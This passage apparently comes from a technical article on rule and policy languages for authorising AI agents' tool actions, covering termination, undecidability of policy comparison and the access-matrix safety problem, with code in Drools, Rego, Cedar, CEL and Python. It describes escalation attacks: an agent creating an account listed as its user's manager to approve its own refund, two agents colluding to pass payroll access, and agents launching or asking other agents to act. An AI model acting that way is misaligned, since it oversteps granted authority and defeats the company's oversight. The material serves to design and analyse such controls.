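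In a production-rule system, a rule carries out an action when its conditions hold. The action may add, change or delete facts, whereas a fact derived in Datalog stays. CLIPS, a long-established tool for building expert systems, picks the rule at the top of a list called the agenda and runs its actions. It then updates the agenda, because the actions may have made other rules applicable or inapplicable, and repeats the cycle until no rule is left or the engine reaches a limit on the number of rules it may run.

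Drools, a widely used engine for business rules, works in a similar cycle. According to Apache KIE's *Drools rule engine*, the cycle ends only if no rule can run. One instruction of the adding machine could look like this in Drools:

```
rule "q1: add 1 to A"
when
  $m : Machine(state == "q1")
then
  modify($m) { setA($m.getA() + 1), setState("q2") }
end
```

After this rule changes the state to q2, the rule for q2 applies and changes it back to q1. Despite its name, a *stateless* session in Drools runs the same cycle within each call. It only discards data between calls.

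Removing arithmetic from Drools wouldn't be enough to limit its computing power. By default, Drools treats two inserted objects with identical contents as separate facts, so the number of identical objects could serve as a counter. One rule inserts an object to add 1, another deletes an object to subtract 1, and a condition with `not` tests whether the count is zero.

Drools has settings against runaway rules. Red Hat's *Rule Attributes* warns that a rule that modifies a fact may activate itself again and loop forever, and offers the `no-loop` attribute to prevent this. But the adding machine's two main rules take turns, so neither needs to activate itself. Even within a single `no-loop` rule, one action can still set off a different action, as the Drools developer Fusco explained in *no-loop attribute and named consequences* when closing a bug report.

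A stronger attribute, `lock-on-active`, discards new activations no matter which rule caused the change, according to Red Hat's *Rule attributes in DRL*. It would stop the adding machine if all the machine's rules had it and belonged to the same group. But policy writers set it rule by rule, so it limits an individual policy, not what the language can compute.

Both systems also have foreign functions. CLIPS can call procedures from other languages, and the action part of a Drools rule can contain Java code. A Java loop inside a single action can run forever without using the agenda.

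### Soufflé and Rego

The name "Datalog" on a product doesn't guarantee termination. Soufflé is a fast Datalog engine, and Soufflé's *Introduction to Datalog* openly states that its arithmetic makes the language equivalent to a Turing machine. The tutorial gives an example of a program that never stops:

```
A(0).
A(i + 1) :- A(i).
```

A second example, which adds the condition `x < 9` to a similar rule, terminates. Soufflé's `autoinc()` function produces a new number each time a rule uses it, but the language doesn't allow it in recursive relations. Rules can therefore label existing items with new numbers but can't use those numbers to generate more.

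The rest of Soufflé has fewer restrictions. Its records can contain other records of the same type, so a recursive rule can build lists of any length. In *Algebraic Data Types*, Zucker defines the successor function as a Soufflé data type and writes a rule that would count forever if he didn't limit the relation's size to ten. Users can also extend Soufflé with functions written in C or C++. A policy engine built on Soufflé could guarantee termination only if it rejected policies that used these features without a bound.

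Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent, has arithmetic and nested data but no recursion. Open Policy Agent's *rego_recursion_error* explains that policy evaluation should be known to terminate, which `while` loops and recursive references can't reasonably guarantee. The compiler rejects a rule that refers to itself or two rules that refer to each other. It also rejects a rule that looks up data under a name taken from the request if that name could be the policy's own.

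*Policy as Code, Policy as Type* (Fuchs, 2025) describes Rego and HashiCorp's policy language, Sentinel, as descendants of Datalog that their designers deliberately weakened so that every call ends with an answer. Rego's ban on recursion also excludes some harmless rules. For example, its compiler would reject the recursive `above` rule, which always finishes in Datalog.

Rego's guarantee covers rules and functions written in Rego. Open Policy Agent's *package rego*, which documents the Go interface, lists ways to register Go functions that policies can call like built-in ones. If a company registered a Go function that searched for an approval in an endless loop, a Rego policy that called it could hang on r17 even without recursion. An auditor therefore needs the list of registered functions as well as the policy.

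### When removing a feature is enough

Removing recursion makes logic programs with function symbols decidable, provided that no foreign functions remain. Each rule can then add only a limited number of layers to a term, and no chain of rules returns to its start. Dantsin and colleagues report this result, although the worst case still appears to take exponential time. Even a single recursive rule, together with a set of facts, can make a program undecidable.

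A language can also keep both features and restrict how they combine. For example, it can require that every rule have only one condition, that the rule's head be at least as large as that condition, and that no variable occur more often in the condition than in the head. An engine that works backwards from the request then never produces a goal larger than the one it started with, so it has only finitely many goals to examine. The rule `number(s(X)) :- number(X)` satisfies these restrictions. Forward chaining with it never ends, but a backward search can answer any question about a particular number. The adding machine violates the restrictions in the rule that subtracts 1, because the condition contains `s(B)` where the head has only `B`.

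Function symbols are not always the source of the power. Gabbrielli, Mauro and colleagues (2010), in *Decidability properties for fragments of CHR*, examined Constraint Handling Rules, a language whose rules replace facts in a shared store with other facts. Without function symbols it remains Turing-complete, because a rule can create fresh variables and link them into a chain that serves as memory. The language loses full power only with a further restriction:

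| Function symbols | Rules that match several facts at once | Rules that create new variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Turing-complete |
| No | Yes | Yes | Turing-complete |
| No | Yes | No | An algorithm can decide whether some run goes on forever |
| No | No | Yes | An algorithm can decide whether some run ends |

In the third row, the store can still accumulate copies of the same fact, so the rules can count. They can't test for zero, because any step that is possible with a few copies is also possible with more. Drools can test for zero with `not`, so its groups of identical objects work as full counters.

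Some rule languages with arithmetic are also decidable only in restricted forms. *Initial Limit Datalog* (2021) concerns a version of Datalog over the whole numbers in which numerical facts express only upper or lower bounds. The basic language is decidable. If predicates can take other predicates as arguments, however, rules can define multiplication and therefore express polynomial equations. This makes the language undecidable, because no algorithm can determine for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution.

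Limiting the size of numbers always makes the set of counter values finite, but the limit has to be small to be useful. Two 64-bit counters have 2<sup>128</sup> combinations of values, about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. An engine could in theory run until a combination repeated, but that could take too long for a customer waiting for a refund. The limit of three management levels ends the evaluation after a few facts.

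Designers can also allow recursion only where a checker can establish that it ends. Fuchs proposes writing policies in Agda, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, whose compiler checks that every recursive function terminates. The `above` relation could then stay in the policy if it were written so that the compiler could recognise that it ends, for example by removing each manager from the list of people still to visit.

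## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves possible

A rule language that can express any computation may leave a request without a verdict. Designers can avoid this by choosing a language in which every check finishes, but a company usually wants to know more about its policy than how it treats one refund. Discussions of policy languages often run four questions together:

| Name | Question | Example |
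|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Does this request get a verdict? | Will the engine answer on r17? |
| Scope | What does the policy permit over all requests? | Can it ever permit a refund over 500 without an approval? |
| Comparison | Does a new version permit more than the old one? | Does this week's edit let through any refund that last week's policy refused? |
| Safety | Can some sequence of state changes give a subject a right it should not have? | Can Ana's agent reach a state in which it can approve its own refunds? |

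The verdict question concerns one request and one set of facts. The scope and comparison questions cover every request and every set of facts the engine might encounter, of which there may be infinitely many. The safety question also covers changes over time, because an action the policy permits can change the facts used in the next check.

### Rice's theorem and policies written as programs

Suppose the company writes its policy in Python, as a function that takes a request and returns true if the agent may go ahead. An auditor would like a tool that reads any such function and reports whether it can ever permit an unapproved refund over 500. No such tool can exist, and a very short policy is enough to show why:

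```python
def permit(request):
    run_other_program()
    return True
```

This policy permits everything, including an unapproved refund of 8,000, if the other program halts, and permits nothing if that program runs forever. A tool that always answered the auditor correctly would therefore reveal whether the other program halts. Since that program could be any program, the tool would solve the halting problem.

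Almost any question about what a program permits is undecidable, as the auditor's is. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proves a general result about sets whose members a program can list. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its set has the property. The requests that a policy permits form such a set, because a computer can run the policy on all possible requests in parallel, a few steps at a time, and list each one that it permits. The result therefore covers properties such as "contains no unapproved refund over 500" and "contains the same requests as last week's policy".

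The theorem applies to the set of requests a policy permits, not to its text, so software can still easily check whether a policy contains a `while` loop or imports a networking library.

Comparing two versions of a policy written in a general-purpose language is even harder than answering the auditor's original question. If a policy permits some unapproved refund over 500, a tool that tries all requests in parallel will eventually find it. To show that a new version permits more than the old one, the tool would also have to establish that the old version never permits a certain request, and the old version may still be running on that request. So no tool can always confirm that the new version permits more, or always confirm that it doesn't.

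Requiring every policy to finish doesn't solve this. The following policy runs the other program for a limited number of steps, equal to the amount of the refund, and permits the refund if the program has halted by then:

```python
def permit(request):
    return halts_within(other_program, request.amount)
```

Every request now gets a verdict. But if amounts have no upper limit, the policy permits some refund exactly when the other program halts, so the scope question is as hard as before. Rice reached a similar conclusion about programs that list sets. His result still holds if every program always returns a value, and even if programs can only use loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts.

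### Datalog policies that finish but cannot be compared

Datalog is much weaker than Python, and evaluating a fixed Datalog policy takes polynomial time in the number of facts. Even so, Shmueli (1993) proved in *Equivalence of Datalog Queries Is Undecidable* that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of recursive Datalog programs, whether one returns everything that the other returns. This is the comparison question, which database researchers call *containment*. Whether two programs always return the same results, called *equivalence*, is also undecidable.

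Shmueli's proof uses grammars. A shorter one, which Krötzsch (2025), in *Database Theory*, teaches, uses a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. The puzzle consists of numbered pairs of words. A solution is a sequence of numbers for which the first words, joined together, spell the same string as the second words. Take these two pairs:

| Number | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aa | a |
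| 2 | b | aab |

The sequence 1, 1, 2 is a solution, because aa + aa + b and a + a + aab both spell "aaaab". No algorithm can determine for every list of pairs whether a solution exists.

Datalog rules can't build strings, so they can't search for a solution. They can check one that is already in the facts, however. The facts `a(1,2)`, `a(2,3)`, `a(3,4)`, `a(4,5)` and `b(5,6)` spell "aaaab" as a chain, much as an agent's log records one event after another. Now imagine two versions of a policy:

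- The new version permits r17 if the chain is a solution. Its recursive rules move two markers along the chain, one over the first words and one over the second words, and permit the refund if both stop at the same place.
- The old version permits r17 if the facts are malformed, meaning that two paths with the same start and end spell different strings. Without this, a database with two separate paths could pass as a solution.

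The new version permits something the old one refuses exactly when a well-formed chain solves the puzzle, so an algorithm that could compare any two Datalog policies would solve every such puzzle.

Each check in this construction is fast, but the chain can have any length, so there are infinitely many sets of facts to consider. A tool that tries larger and larger sets will eventually find a difference if there is one, but it may search forever if there is none.

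The scope question has a mixed answer in pure Datalog. Whether a policy can ever permit anything is easy to decide. If the rules name no particular people or refunds, Shmueli's test uses only one database, which contains a single invented name and one fact for each kind of input, such as `reports_to(a, a)` and `approved(a, a)`. Any facts that lead to a permission still match the same rules after every name in them is replaced with `a`, so if this database yields no permission, no database does.

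Adding "not" removes this shortcut, even if it is stratified. A policy could then contain the following rule:

```
gap(R) :- new_permit(R), not old_permit(R).
```

Checking whether `gap` can ever hold is the same as comparing the two versions, so no algorithm can do it for every policy. In Datalog, a forbidding rule that overrides a permitting one has the same effect as this "not", so a policy that combines the two has the same problem. According to Krötzsch, containment is also undecidable for first-order queries, which allow "not" but no recursion. It is decidable for conjunctive queries, which allow neither.

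A company can also check a recursive policy against a simpler requirement, such as "every permitted refund over 500 has an approval from somebody". For pure Datalog, this check is decidable if the requirement uses neither recursion nor "not". But Barceló, Romero and Vardi call its complexity prohibitive in *Does Query Evaluation Tractability Help Query Containment?*, because the worst-case running time grows as an exponential of an exponential. The company's real requirement, an approval from somebody above Ana, is recursive, so this result doesn't cover it. Cedar also lets one rule forbid what another permits, but its designers restricted the rest of the language so that software can answer scope and comparison questions automatically.

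### Rights that spread through permitted actions

Suppose the company gives Ana's agent a fourth tool, `create_account`, which adds temporary staff to the directory and records who reports to whom. The agent creates an account called temp1, records it as one of Ana's managers, and uses it to approve r17. The facts now include `reports_to(ana, temp1)` and `approved(temp1, r17)`. The engine derives `above(ana, temp1)` in one round and `permit(r17)` in the next. It has applied its rules correctly and every check has finished immediately, but Ana's agent has approved its own refund.

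In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied the general form of this problem. Their model stores all rights in an *access matrix*, with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects are also objects, so they have columns too. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object.

Only six primitive operations can change the matrix. They enter a right into a cell, delete a right from a cell, create a subject, create an object, destroy a subject, or destroy an object. Subjects use these operations through *commands*, each of which tests whether certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed list of operations. Two commands are enough for an agent that creates files and shares them with a helper:

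```
command create_file(agent, file)
    create object file
    enter own into (agent, file)
end

command share(agent, helper, file)
    if own in (agent, file)
    then enter read into (helper, file)
end
```

After the agent has created a file called report and shared it, the new column of the matrix looks like this:

| | report |
|---|---|
| agent | own |
| helper | read |

Harrison and colleagues kept the commands simple to avoid building unrestricted computing power into the model. A command can't loop, call another command or test that a right is absent.

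The *safety question* is whether, from a given starting matrix, some sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not contain it before. An owner who shares a file on purpose also adds a right in this way, so Harrison and colleagues suggest first removing the trusted subjects from the matrix. To find out whether the helper could pass on its access to the report, the company would remove the agent from the matrix and ask whether anyone else could still gain the right to read the report.

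### A Turing machine in the access matrix

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every matrix and every list of commands. In their proof, they encode a Turing machine's tape in the matrix. Each cell becomes a subject that owns the next one, which puts the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject under the reading head also has a right that represents the machine's current state, and the last subject has a right called `end`.

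Here is the matrix for a tape that reads W, X, Y, Z, with the machine in state q and its head on the second cell:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | own | | |
| s2 | | X, q | own | |
| s3 | | | Y | own |
| s4 | | | | Z, end |

Suppose the machine has the instruction "in state q on symbol X, write Y, move left and go to state p". One command carries it out:

```
command move_left(s, t)
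    if own in (s, t) and q in (t, t) and X in (t, t)
    then delete q from (t, t)
         delete X from (t, t)
         enter p into (s, s)
         enter Y into (t, t)
end
```

When the command runs on s1 and s2, the second cell changes from X to Y, and the state p appears at s1. Moves to the right work the same way. If the head passes the end of the tape, another command creates a new subject, gives it a blank symbol, and makes it the last in the chain. The tape can therefore grow without limit.

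At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix follows the machine exactly. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears somewhere in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. Deciding whether the right can appear would therefore solve the halting problem.

The safety question can remain undecidable even when the list of commands is fixed. A single list can simulate a universal machine, whatever program the machine runs, and no algorithm can answer the safety question for that list on every starting matrix. Deciding any single request is still trivial, because each command tests at most three rights.

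### Restrictions that make safety decidable

Harrison and colleagues found an algorithm that decides whether a right can leak in systems where every command contains only one operation. No command can both create an object and give somebody rights over it, so every new object starts with an empty column. Commands can check only the rights in an object's cells, so an attacker gains nothing by creating more than one subject. The shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right therefore needs at most one creation, and every other step enters a right into a cell that lacked it.

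With *g* rights, *s* subjects and *o* objects at the start, Harrison and colleagues show that the leak takes at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 steps. For 3 rights, 4 subjects and 10 objects, that is 166. The algorithm takes polynomial time for a fixed list of commands. If the commands are part of the input, the problem is NP-complete, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Harrison and colleagues considered the one-operation class too restricted for real systems, since even `create_file` needs two operations, one to create the file and one to make the agent its owner.

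About thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found errors in this analysis. The proof for one-operation commands ignores all deletions, on the assumption that taking a right away never helps anybody obtain it. But suppose a subject already has the right *r* over itself, and there are two commands, one that deletes *r* and one that enters it. If the subject loses the right and regains it, the second command enters *r* into a cell that did not contain it just before, which is a leak by the 1976 definition. This leak is possible only because of the deletion. Several textbooks had repeated the faulty proof. Tripunitara and Li gave a longer proof and confirmed that the problem is NP-complete.

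Tripunitara and Li also found five flaws in a method for turning a question about one particular object into the general safety question. For example, the method can fail if somebody destroys the object and creates it again. They instead translated the general safety question into the question about a particular object, which shows that the question about a particular object is undecidable too.

Much of the trouble with the 1976 definition of safety comes from the word "before", which there means a moment earlier. Tripunitara and Li argue that the safety question should instead compare each later matrix with the starting one. If a company withdraws an agent's access every night and restores it every morning, the 1976 definition counts each restoration as a leak, but theirs does not. The original bound still holds under their definition, and the general question remains undecidable, as the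 Turing-machine proof shows.

The *take-grant model* allows unlimited creation but fixes the rules by which rights can move. It represents a system as a graph, with arrows from subjects to the things they have rights over. A subject with the right *take* over another can copy any right the other holds. A subject with the right *grant* over another can give it any right it holds itself. Subjects can also create new nodes and give up rights. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) gives an algorithm for this model that runs in time proportional to the size of the graph.

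Even with these few rules, rights can move in unexpected ways. Suppose an archive agent can read the payroll file and has the right *take* over the refund agent. It seems that rights could only flow towards the archive agent. But if the two cooperate, perhaps because the same malicious text has reached both, the refund agent can obtain the payroll file in four steps:

1. The refund agent creates a new node and receives *take* and *grant* over it.
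2. The archive agent takes the *grant* right over that node from the refund agent.
3. The archive agent grants the node the right to read the payroll file.
4. The refund agent takes that right from the node.

If every node is an active subject, a right can pass along any chain of take and grant arrows, whatever their direction, so the algorithm only has to search for a chain. Passive objects such as files complicate the conditions, but the running time stays linear.

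The drawback of the take-grant model is that a company can't add its own conditions, such as requiring Ben's approval before an agent passes on a right. Some models with richer rules can still be analyzed efficiently. For the Graham-Denning scheme, an early design in which the owner of a file decides who may use it, an algorithm does this in time cubic in the size of the input.

### Agents that create resources and delegate tasks

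The safety question arises whenever an agent's tools can create accounts, credentials or other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the basic case, in which an agent that lacks a permission configures and launches another agent to carry out the action. The paper also covers an agent that asks another, which has the permission, to act for it. Language models are prone to comply because developers don't generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds the case of agents that can't access sensitive data themselves but can approve access for others. A review that examines each agent's permissions separately can miss all three cases.

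One remedy is to require that delegation only narrow rights. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a user's authorisation becomes a grant that specifies the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the destinations and how many times agents may delegate further. An agent can pass on a narrower version of this grant but can't add anything to it. No search is therefore needed to show that a chain of agents, however long, can't hold more authority than the original grant.

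For this to work, the monitor has to recognise every action that confers authority. Ana's agent edited a directory to list temp1 as her manager. The edit didn't obviously pass on a right, but under the policy the new entry conferred the power to approve refunds. A company that wants to ensure that delegation can only narrow rights must treat such an edit as a grant of authority.

Narrowing also doesn't control totals. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that two agents that may each make one purchase can make two between them. Two helpers with a limit of 500 each can pay out 1,000. Wei and Xiong propose a shared budget from which the system reserves an amount in a single indivisible step, so that two helpers can't both spend the same money.

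New authority can also come from outside the chain. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to start a machine in the cloud. The same call can return a machine that may only read the task's data, or one attached to a much more powerful service identity. AWS therefore separates the permission to start a machine from the permission to give it a particular role.

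Zhu and Wang extend this idea to other resources. Their system holds each new resource in quarantine, queries the provider about what the resource can actually do, and releases it only if the agent's total authority stays within a set limit. The system counts resources by who ultimately controls them, so an agent allowed one worker can't obtain four by signing up under four names. In a test with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both harmless cases completed and none of the 16 unsafe cases started an unauthorised container. Zhu and Wang fixed the cases in advance, so the test provides little evidence about attacks they did not anticipate.

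They cite the 1976 result as a reason for not trying to decide the safety question in general. Their system handles only kinds of resources for which the check is decidable, and it keeps a resource in quarantine if the evidence about it is missing or ambiguous. Palumbo and colleagues exclude part of the problem by assumption, so the guarantees of their Datalog monitor don't cover policies that let an agent change the policy itself.

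### Objections from practice

Undecidability proofs assume unlimited storage, which no real computer has. With a fixed maximum number of subjects and objects, software could in principle examine every access matrix that the commands can produce. Harrison and colleagues accept this but prove that, even when commands cannot create subjects or objects, the safety question is complete for polynomial space, so answering it probably takes exponential time. A matrix with 20 subjects, 20 objects and 3 rights has 2<sup>1200</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>361</sup>. A company with ten employees has 2<sup>100</sup> possible sets of `reports_to` facts.

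The objection is stronger for small searches. The attack through `create_account` needs only one new account, so a tool that tried every sequence of three or four actions would find it quickly. If the tool found no attack, the company would know only that none exists within the limits of the search.

Undecidability also doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular policy correct. Harrison and colleagues compare this to checking whether a grammar is ambiguous, meaning that it allows two readings of the same text. No algorithm can do this for every grammar, but a standard test works for those of most programming languages. The researchers hoped for an equally useful test for protection systems but did not find one.

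Proofs for individual systems can be short. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, Alice owns a file, and the only command that grants the `read` right requires the person granting it to have it already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever obtain it, no matter how many subjects and files Alice creates. The company can make its own policy equally easy to judge by preventing `create_account` from writing `reports_to` facts. If no other permitted action can change those facts or the rules, the set of people above Ana stays fixed, and her agent can't create a new approver.

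Finally, undecidability rules out only a tool that finishes on every policy and always answers yes or no correctly. A tool that sometimes answers "unknown" can still be right whenever it answers "safe". Krötzsch describes a test for Datalog that a company could use in this way. Suppose an employee adds a rule to the refund policy:

```
above(X, Z) :- reports_to(X, Y), reports_to(Y, Z).
```

The test replaces the variables with invented names, say p1, p2 and p3, and gives the old policy the facts `reports_to(p1, p2)` and `reports_to(p2, p3)`. The old policy derives `above(p1, p3)`, so the new rule adds nothing. If every rule in a new version of a pure Datalog policy passes this test, the new version can't permit more than the old one.

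If a rule fails the test, the new version may still be harmless. Renaming `above` to `senior` throughout the policy would change none of its verdicts, but the change would fail the test because the old policy can't derive any `senior` facts. A company that rejects every unproved change would therefore reject this harmless one. Since a tool could avoid ever being wrong by always answering "unknown", its usefulness depends on how often it reaches a definite answer.

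In the table below, "undecidable" means that no algorithm answers the question for every policy in the class. The safety column assumes that permitted actions can create subjects and change rights in the same step. If the set of possible facts is fixed and finite, safety is decidable for every class in which all checks finish.

| Rule language | Verdict | Scope | Comparison | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
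| Comparisons of a request's own fields with fixed values | Always | Decidable | Decidable | Rights stay fixed, because the rules read no stored facts |
| Rules over stored facts, without recursion or "not" | Always | Decidable | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Rules over stored facts, with "not" but no recursion | Always | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Pure Datalog, with recursion but no "not" | Always, in polynomial time as the facts grow | Decidable whether it permits anything; undecidable whether it meets a recursive requirement | Undecidable | Undecidable |
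| Datalog with stratified "not" | Always, in polynomial time as the facts grow | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Datalog with function symbols, or a general-purpose language | Not always | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

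## Choosing between a restricted and an expressive policy language

A company that restricts its policy language can learn more about its policies, but it may be unable to express some of its rules. The table lists seven choices, roughly in order of expressive power.

| Language | What its rules can do | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Flat field-operator-value rules | Compare one field with a fixed value, such as `amount <= 500` | Rules that relate one fact to another |
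| Cedar | Compare facts with each other and test membership of groups within groups | Counting, and conditions on each item of a list |
| Common Expression Language | Apply a condition to each item of a list | Chains of unknown length, and a built-in way to combine permissions with prohibitions |
| Rego | Derive intermediate results, count, add up and call a large library of functions | Recursive rules, and an algorithm that can compare any two policies |
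| Recursive Datalog | Follow chains of any length through any facts | Arithmetic that builds new values, and an algorithm that can compare any two policies |
| Total languages such as Agda and Lean | Any computation that the compiler can see will end | Proofs that software can always find unaided |
| Python | Any computation | A guarantee that every check will finish |

The order from restricted to expressive is only rough. For example, Datalog rules can follow a management chain and Rego rules can't, but Rego can add up a list of refunds and pure Datalog can't.

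### Cedar

In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) write that an authorization language should be expressive, fast, safe and analysable. They acknowledge that expressiveness conflicts with the other three goals. Most of them worked at AWS, where Cedar originated.

A Cedar policy starts with `permit` or `forbid`, names the principal, action and resource it covers, and can then add conditions. The refund rule takes two policies:

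```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 };

permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when {
    context.amount > 500 &&
    context has approval &&
    context.approval.refund == resource &&
    context.approval.amount == context.amount &&
    context.approval.manager != principal &&
    principal in context.approval.manager
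};
```

To keep the example short, the principal is Ana, whose rights the agent is using. The *host code*, the ordinary program that calls the engine and prepares its facts, looks up Chloe's approval and adds it to the context.

The last condition replaces the recursive `above` rule. Cedar represents people, teams and files as *entities*. Each entity can have parents, and `in` tests whether one entity lies anywhere below another. The company therefore has to supply its management chain as a hierarchy of entities:

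| Entity | Parent |
|---|---|
| `User::"ana"` | `User::"ben"` |
| `User::"ben"` | `User::"chloe"` |
| `User::"chloe"` | None |

Cedar follows the links from Ana to Ben to Chloe, so the condition holds and the engine allows r17. The preceding condition is necessary because `in` is also true when an entity is compared with itself, so Ana could otherwise approve her own refunds.

Policy authors can't write any other recursion. If the company also wanted to follow a chain of deputies, it would need a second set of entities, because `in` follows every parent link, whether it leads to a manager or a deputy. The hierarchy also can't contain a cycle. If the directory wrongly lists Chloe as reporting to Ana, the host code has to handle the error before the engine can decide anything.

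Cedar has no loops, and its policies can't change data or contact another system. They read only the request and the entities, so even the current time has to be supplied from outside. In AWS's version of the 90-day rule, the policy reads it from the context. The same request with the same facts always gets the same verdict, so an auditor can repeat a decision months later.

Most of Cedar's operators take constant time, and those that search a set take time proportional to its size. The engine can also skip policies whose principal, action or resource doesn't match the request. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, skipping them made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average.

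Cedar also limits how a condition can look up facts. A condition can only start from the principal, action, resource and context and follow the attributes it names, so it can't search the facts for "some approval" that meets a requirement. Each policy therefore examines a limited number of entities, however large the directory is. This limit is why software can compare any two Cedar policies, even though Cedar combines stored facts with prohibitions, which makes comparison undecidable in languages whose rules can search.

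Cedar also has a *validator*, which checks policies against a description of the facts called a schema. If the schema marks the order's age as optional, the validator rejects a 90-day rule that reads the age without first checking that it exists. This catches the error that would otherwise make the engine skip the prohibition. But an author could satisfy the validator with the condition `context has order_age && context.order_age > 90`, which still doesn't forbid a refund whose order age is missing. The safe version puts the known age in an exception:

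```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
unless { context has order_age && context.order_age <= 90 };
```

### Common Expression Language

Google developed Common Expression Language (CEL) for conditions that fit into a single expression. Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, uses it to check configuration changes. The refund rule could look like this:

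```
amount <= 500 ||
approvals.exists(a, a.amount == amount && a.manager in managers)
```

Here `exists` tries each of r17's approvals in turn. Cedar has no such operator. If both Dana and Chloe approved r17, Cedar's host code would have to choose which approval to put in the context, and if it chose Dana's, the engine would refuse a valid refund.

But CEL has no hierarchy operator, so the host code must work out the complete list of people above Ana and pass it in as `managers`. CEL also returns only the value of one expression, so the host code must deny requests by default and decide what happens when one expression permits a refund and another forbids it.

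CEL has no recursion and can loop only over existing lists, so evaluation ends unless the host adds a function that doesn't. Nested loops can still be slow, so Kubernetes limits how much computation an expression may use.

### Rego

A Rego policy derives values from two nested documents. The `input` document is the request, and `data` holds facts loaded into Open Policy Agent (OPA) beforehand.

```
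package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "issue_refund"
    input.amount <= 500
}

allow if {
    input.action == "issue_refund"
    input.amount > 500
    some approval in data.approvals
    approval.refund == input.refund
    approval.amount == input.amount
    approval.manager != input.user
    approval.manager in graph.reachable(data.managers, {input.user})
}
```

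Either rule is enough to allow the refund, but only if all its conditions hold. The line with `some` searches all stored approvals, so the host code doesn't have to select one.

Although Rego bans recursion, the built-in function `graph.reachable` can replace the `above` rule. It starts from Ana, follows the links in `data.managers` and returns everyone it reaches, including Ana. It visits each person only once, so it finishes even if the directory contains a loop. OPA's developers wrote the recursion in the engine's own code, so policy authors can use it but still can't write a recursion that never ends.

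Rego's rules can also loop only over existing collections, so evaluation finishes. However, the time it takes can depend on the request. For example, `numbers.range(1, input.amount)` calls a built-in function that produces a list with `input.amount` entries. If a policy used this call and the model wrote an amount of a trillion, the engine would try to build a list of that length.

Other built-ins reach outside the engine. `time.now_ns` reads the clock, `rand.intn` returns a random number, and `net.lookup_ip_addr` looks up an address over the network. The most powerful is `http.send`, which can send any web request, including one that changes data on the receiving server. It also lets a policy fetch facts itself, although Fuchs groups Rego with the languages whose callers supply all the facts.

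For r17, a policy could query the approval system directly to check whether Chloe's approval is still valid. This leaves less time for the approval to change between lookup and verdict. But the verdict then depends on another service responding, and an auditor who repeats the check next month may get a different result. A company can prevent such queries by having OPA check each policy against a list of permitted functions and network addresses, which OPA calls *capabilities*.

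### Datalog, total languages and Python

With recursive Datalog, the company can write `above` and a second recursive relation for deputies without a special hierarchy or a library function. However, it no longer has an automatic way to compare policy versions that works for every pair.

Agda and Lean are *total* languages, which accept only functions that return a result for every input. Fuchs uses Agda's proof checker to turn a policy into a data type whose values are proofs that a request obeys the policy. The company could define the type "this refund is permitted" with two ways to build a value. One would require a proof that the amount is at most 500, and the other would require a matching approval and a proof that the approver is above Ana.

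The function that pays refunds could then require such a value as an argument, so the program wouldn't compile if a programmer forgot the policy check. None of the other six languages connects the check to the action in this way.

Fuchs also writes what he calls regression proofs. In one example, he sorts network protocols into three categories and proves that each protocol belongs to exactly one. If somebody adds a protocol without categorizing it, the proof fails and the compiler rejects the program. Facts from outside, such as a response from a staff directory, enter the code as *postulates*, statements that Agda accepts without proof. An auditor can search the code for these postulates.

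Somebody has to write the proofs, and few people who set refund policies know Agda. Guaranteed termination also doesn't limit the running time. Agda accepts the Ackermann function, whose value for the inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits. Policy writers can also switch off some of the compiler's checks. Fuchs does this in his video service example, where an instruction above the record for users disables the positivity check, which helps guarantee termination and consistency.

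Python needs no proofs and no special operators:

```python
def permit(user, refund, amount, approval):
    if amount <= 500:
        return True
    if approval is None:
        return False
    if approval.refund != refund or approval.amount != amount:
        return False
    person = manager_of(user)
    while person is not None:
        if person == approval.manager:
            return True
        person = manager_of(person)
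    return False
```

Many more people can read this code than can read Agda, and it works when the directory is correct. But if the directory mistakenly lists Chloe as reporting to Ana, and only Dana has approved r17, the loop never ends. The language also doesn't prevent `manager_of` from writing to a database or contacting a stranger's server.

### Where the missing computation goes

Fuchs makes the main objection to restricted languages. When a rule doesn't fit the language, developers write extra code around the engine, and the policy system can't control that code. He thinks that code creates opportunities for both mistakes and attacks.

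The refund example supports him. Cedar needs Ana's management chain as entities, so the host code might collect it from the directory like this:

```python
def management_chain(user):
    links = []
    while manager_of(user) is not None:
        links.append((user, manager_of(user)))
        user = manager_of(user)
    return links
```

This is much the same loop as in the Python policy, and it runs forever on the same faulty directory. Cedar's termination guarantee still holds, but it doesn't help the customer because Cedar never receives the request. Tools that analyse Cedar policies don't read this function.

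Counting causes a similar problem. One of Fuchs's examples is a company officer who may transfer money at most five times a day. In Cedar, the rule can only compare a number such as `context.transfers_today` with 5. The host code decides whether a failed transfer counts and which time zone defines the day, so the number could be wrong even if an analysis of the policy finds no fault.

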